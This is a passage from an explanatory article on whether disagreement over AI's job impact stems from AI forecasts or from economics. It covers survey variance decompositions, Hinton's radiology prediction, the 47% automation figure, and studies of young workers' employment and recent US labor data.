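Tom Cunningham, an economist now working as a researcher at METR, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his view that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, Acemoglu and Amodei would make similar job forecasts once they agreed on what future models will be able to do.

Two invented pairs of economists show how the survey can test this. The first pair disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is. Both expect participation of 50% under rapid progress and 60% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, so their overall forecasts are 56% and 59%. The second pair disagree only about what AI will do to work. Both give rapid progress a 10% chance, but one expects participation of 45% under rapid progress and 55% otherwise, while the other expects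 60% either way. Their overall forecasts are 54% and 60%.

Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers, so respondents gave a range as well as a best guess. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's range, pooled the curves and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. They then divided it into four parts. For economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, the shares were as follows:

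| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome at a given level of AI | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about the outcome at a given level of AI | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which level of AI will arrive | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which level of AI will arrive | 0.2% |

Because variance is calculated from squared distances, the contrast between 39.7% and 0.2% looks more extreme than it is. The standard deviation is about 4.2 percentage points of participation for disagreement about effects and about 0.3 points for disagreement about the pace of AI, so the first is still about fourteen times the second. When Karger and colleagues pooled economists and AI experts, the two shares were 51.5% and 0.4%, so the result still counts against Cunningham's view with the AI experts included.

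The method is biased against him. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only in the overall forecast and under rapid progress, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore appear to disagree about economics. This probably doesn't matter much, because economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 2.2 points apart. Moving 40 points of probability from one scenario to the other would change a forecast by less than a point.

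A bigger problem is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the forecast is for 2050. Two economists could agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about AI over the following twenty years, and the method would again count this as a disagreement about effects. The forecasts for 2030 avoid this problem, and they show a weaker but still clear pattern, with shares of 11.6% and 0.2%. The scenarios also combine office skills with robotics, so two people who imagine rapid progress may be imagining robots with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, since respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

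Cunningham could still be right about the most prominent people in the debate. LeCun and Amodei disagree about AI itself, including how well it can reason. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model requires machines that can do every task, which goes beyond the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations about AI. Tawil avoids choosing between the two explanations by treating the pace of AI and the barriers to adopting it as parts of a single dispute.

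### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom about 3% finished the survey and 121 remained after checks. Only two of the 69 economists were from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, so the survey provides little evidence about the views of the people on LeCun's list. The participating economists were younger, more often male and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, which changed the results only slightly, but they did not do the same for the AI experts.

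The survey also displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. Respondents who had just seen forty years of participation figures may have been reluctant to forecast a number far outside that range. This could have made every group's forecasts too conservative and made the groups look more alike than they are.

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month, ran a shorter version of the survey with 231 respondents. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. This may be because the panel consists of different people, but economists may also have raised their expectations as AI improved over the winter. If so, the 14% figure is already out of date. The economic forecasts hardly differed between the two surveys.

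The panel also included 51 computer scientists, who were not a separate group in the main survey. Their median estimate of the chance of rapid progress was 15%, against the economists' 20%. Yet if progress was rapid, they expected participation of 50% in 2050, against the economists' 55%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less. These computer scientists were more pessimistic about work than the economists without being more optimistic about AI, which is evidence that the dispute is not only about the technology.

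### What economists mean by job losses

Shorter polls are harder to interpret. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, about AI and work (MIT Stone Center, *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*, 2026). Bharat Chandar, who was also on the panel, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and two a net gain. All 15 who answered thought AI would raise productivity.

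Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's productivity gains is low, and his co-author Restrepo were two of the five who expected a net loss. All five also thought AI would replace workers more than complement them and would reduce demand for office workers.

Chandar, another of the five, was thinking about roughly the next fifty years, since the question had no time limit. He expects AI to make people so much richer that many will choose not to work, living partly on investments or government payments. Someone else might have given the same answer because they expected mass layoffs by 2030. Chandar suspects that "no change" also covered different views, and that some of the eight meant a very small change or a very uncertain one.

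He also thinks most economists treat such forecasts as a simplified model in which only AI changes. His own answer left out wars, bans on data centers and everything else that might happen in fifty years, and he says he would hesitate to bet much money on it. A superforecaster would try to include those possibilities. So an economist and a technologist who give different numbers may be answering different questions.

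A poll by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, did set a time limit, asking a panel of economists about AI's effect on US employment over the next year. Of the panel, 52% expected at least a mild drag, 35% a net gain and 13% no effect. On average, the panel forecast that unemployment would rise from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. Most of these economists agreed with Amodei about the direction of the change but expected it to be tiny.

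### The "We Must Act Now" statement

Economists have become more willing to say that large job losses are possible. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* quotes Daniel Rock, a University of Pennsylvania economist who studies AI. He did not think AI had hit the labor market yet, but added, "I think it's coming."

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and the economist Ajay Agrawal published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now." More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it at its release, including Acemoglu and 15 other Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Autor and his fellow co-directors of the MIT Stone Center also signed, according to the center's own *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, including those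 of Paul Krugman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

Three of the five economists LeCun recommended had signed a warning about AI. Bengio, whom LeCun had told people to ignore on this subject, had also signed, as the Daily Herald reported.

The statement is much more cautious than Amodei's forecast, so signing it does not imply agreement with him. It says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years," and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks this "could bring," alongside opportunities such as big gains in living standards. It gives no probability, number of jobs or unemployment rate, and Fortune (2026) describes it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions.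 Its only firm demand is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders start studying the economics of transformative AI and building institutions to steer it now. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and expects 6% unemployment if it happens, could sign the statement without changing either estimate.

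## Past forecasts and the labor data so far

The "We Must Act Now" statement isn't specific enough to check, but some older forecasts were. Technologists have generally predicted AI's capabilities better than its effects on jobs.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now." According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), he thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform human radiologists within five years. He said it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

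The number of radiologists in the US has instead grown by about 10%, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's forecast in person in 2016, gives a lower figure of $520,000, which is still 48% more than in 2015. Radiology is the second-best-paid specialty in American medicine. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever.

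Hinton was much closer to right about the software. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a free model from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department now uses more than 250 AI models, yet The Decoder reports that it employs over 400 radiologists, up from about 260 in 2016.

Part of the explanation is that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they are used at a different hospital, and regulation slows their adoption. Another part is that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, by Mousa's figures. The rest goes mostly on talking to patients, teaching and administration. If AI did all of the interpreting and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 56% more patients (1 ÷ 0.64). If demand stayed flat, hospitals would then need 36%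 fewer radiologists, which would be a serious loss but no reason to stop training them altogether. If demand grew by 56%, hospitals would need as many as before.

Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. His correction about the technology is fair, but his career advice made sense only if radiologists did little besides image analysis. Gans, who heard the same talk, later co-wrote a book listing five roles in medical imaging that would stay with people. In this case, LeCun's advice to listen to the economist would have worked well.

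A month after the correction, Hinton gave career advice again, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. He suggested training as a plumber, because AI would take a long time to match people at physical work, and said that paralegals would not be needed for very long. This time he considered demand. He described a relative who answers complaint letters for a health service and who, with a chatbot, now needs five minutes per letter instead of 25, so her employer needs far fewer people like her. He thought doctors would be different, because patients would use much more health care if it became cheaper. This elasticity argument is better than the one he made in 2016. In December 2025 he told CNN that AI would become able to replace many more jobs during 2026. That is a claim about ability, so the employment figures for 2026 can't refute it.

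### How 47% became a forecast

The best-known number in the debate is a 2013 estimate that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. It comes from *The Future of Employment*, by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the technologist Michael Osborne, both of Oxford University.

With help from machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. An algorithm then learned which traits went with each label, such as how much a job depends on originality, persuasion or finger dexterity, and used them to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations in their data was automatable. For paralegals, the estimate was 94%. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and these employed 47% of the workforce.

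Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what computers could do, not how many jobs employers would actually automate. They left out wages, regulation and the new tasks that might appear. Many people still read the paper as predicting that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne invited that misreading by calling the jobs "at risk" and suggesting a period of perhaps a decade or two. A reader who sees 94% next to "paralegals" will naturally take it as the chance that those jobs will disappear.

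The method also assumed that everybody with the same job title does the same work. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those clerks could do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn recalculated the risk for each worker, the high-risk share of American jobs fell to 9%. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise in 2018 with better data and got 14% across 32 countries. Like the 47%, these figures are not forecasts of job losses, and they predate chatbots that can draft a contract.

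Newer figures carry the same risk. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and about 60% in rich countries, but it thought roughly half of the exposed jobs in rich countries might benefit. Goldman Sachs wrote in 2023 that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. In June 2026 the bank raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that AI could displace to just over 9%, which PYMNTS reported under the headline *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). But according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the bank had spread the 15 million job losses over the whole transition to AI and expected new occupations to replace many of them.

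Senator Bernie Sanders's staff went further in an October 2025 report, which warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They used ChatGPT to assess job descriptions, so the figure is a chatbot's estimate of exposure with a ten-year time frame added.

### Who underestimated AI

Forecasts of AI's abilities, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18.

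| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
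| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

The mathematics forecast weakens the case for deferring to technologists as a group, since those researchers had all published at top AI conferences and were off by almost three decades. The leaders of AI companies may have done better partly because they see models before anyone else. If so, their advantage would apply to the next year or two of AI progress and be much smaller for events in 2035.

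The ranking is reversed on employment. Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI were right that it would not yet have a large effect on jobs, while Altman has admitted that he expected more entry-level losses by now. Todd's scoring is informal and covers a period when progress sped up, which favors optimists. Still, AI became more capable than almost anyone expected, and the predicted disruption hasn't shown up in the overall figures. That is hard to explain if job losses follow quickly from ability.

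### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI's effect on jobs may have shown up among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

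Across all ages, they found no evidence of widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22–25 were the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the three less exposed groups. This left their employment in the more exposed groups 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

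Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, which makes a general slump in those occupations a less likely explanation, because a slump should hurt them too. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks and absent where they mostly use it to augment their work.

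Employers have cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, but they have not pushed more of them out. The rate at which young workers leave these jobs has fallen at least as much as elsewhere. This matches the sequence Axios described in 2025.

It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so a weak market for graduates could produce the same pattern. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 percentage points to about 9, and the margin of error then includes zero. But the adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect. AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, and it may hurt recent graduates for that reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap in jobs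 that don't require a degree.

Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged during the pandemic, when office workers were better protected than waiters. By November 2022 the two groups had returned to roughly their earlier positions, so the later decline is more than a return to normal. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the ADP records overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations.

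The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline after adjusting for shocks at each firm, such as a company freezing all its hiring. The newer 19% figure leaves out that adjustment, so comparing the two exaggerates how much the decline has grown. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say that the adjusted estimates still show a decline but now depend more on how they set up the calculation. They don't regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

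### Studies that find little change

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including law, accounting and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The data rule out average effects of more than a couple of percent. Chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time on average. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before many companies were using AI agents.

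The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, examined the whole American labor market in October 2025. Its researchers calculated how many workers would have to switch occupations for the mix of jobs in November 2022 to match the current one. The mix had changed only slightly faster than it did after the arrival of personal computers and the internet, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

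Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported in March 2026 that unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI had not risen relative to that of unexposed workers. Their data would have revealed a doubling from 3% to 6%, had one occurred. They did, however, find tentative signs that workers aged 22–25 were having more trouble finding jobs in exposed occupations. Anthropic's chief executive is the best-known person predicting white-collar unemployment from AI, so the economists had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

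These results can all be true at once. People aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the workers in the ADP sample, so even a steep decline in their hiring barely changes a national average. If no law firm will hire a graduate and she takes a restaurant job or stays in college instead, she isn't counted as unemployed.

### Layoffs and the November jobs report

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The bank also estimates that construction work linked to data centers has added 319,000 jobs since 2022, compared with the normal trend in construction. The difference between these figures doesn't measure AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out vacancies that companies never fill, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found most of the effect, and the construction jobs end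 when the buildings are finished. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

As of June, Goldman estimated that AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. Over a year, that is less than 0.1% of the American labor force. The number of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI has been erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October.

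The latest official figures look weak but don't clearly point to AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and links the weakness to high interest rates and inflation. Unemployment fell to 4%, from the 4.4% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported for December 2025. It could fall while employers cut jobs partly because the labor force shrank by 178,000 people in November. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) puts labor force participation at 61.8% and quotes the economist Dean Baker, who warns against reading much into one month. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which he considers about enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero.

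Low unemployment now is also weak evidence about what happens in the next recession. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the job losses from several years of AI progress could come within a few months. Goldman expects the current market, in which employers do little hiring or firing, to last about another year (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

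The period Amodei originally forecast runs until May 2030, so these figures can't prove him wrong yet. Unemployment would have to rise by six points to reach the bottom of his range, and it rose by five in less than two years after the end of 2007. But for half of entry-level office jobs to disappear by then, as he forecast, employers would have to cut them much faster than they have so far. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure grew by four points in eleven months. At that rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and part of that would reflect growth in less exposed jobs rather than losses in exposed ones.
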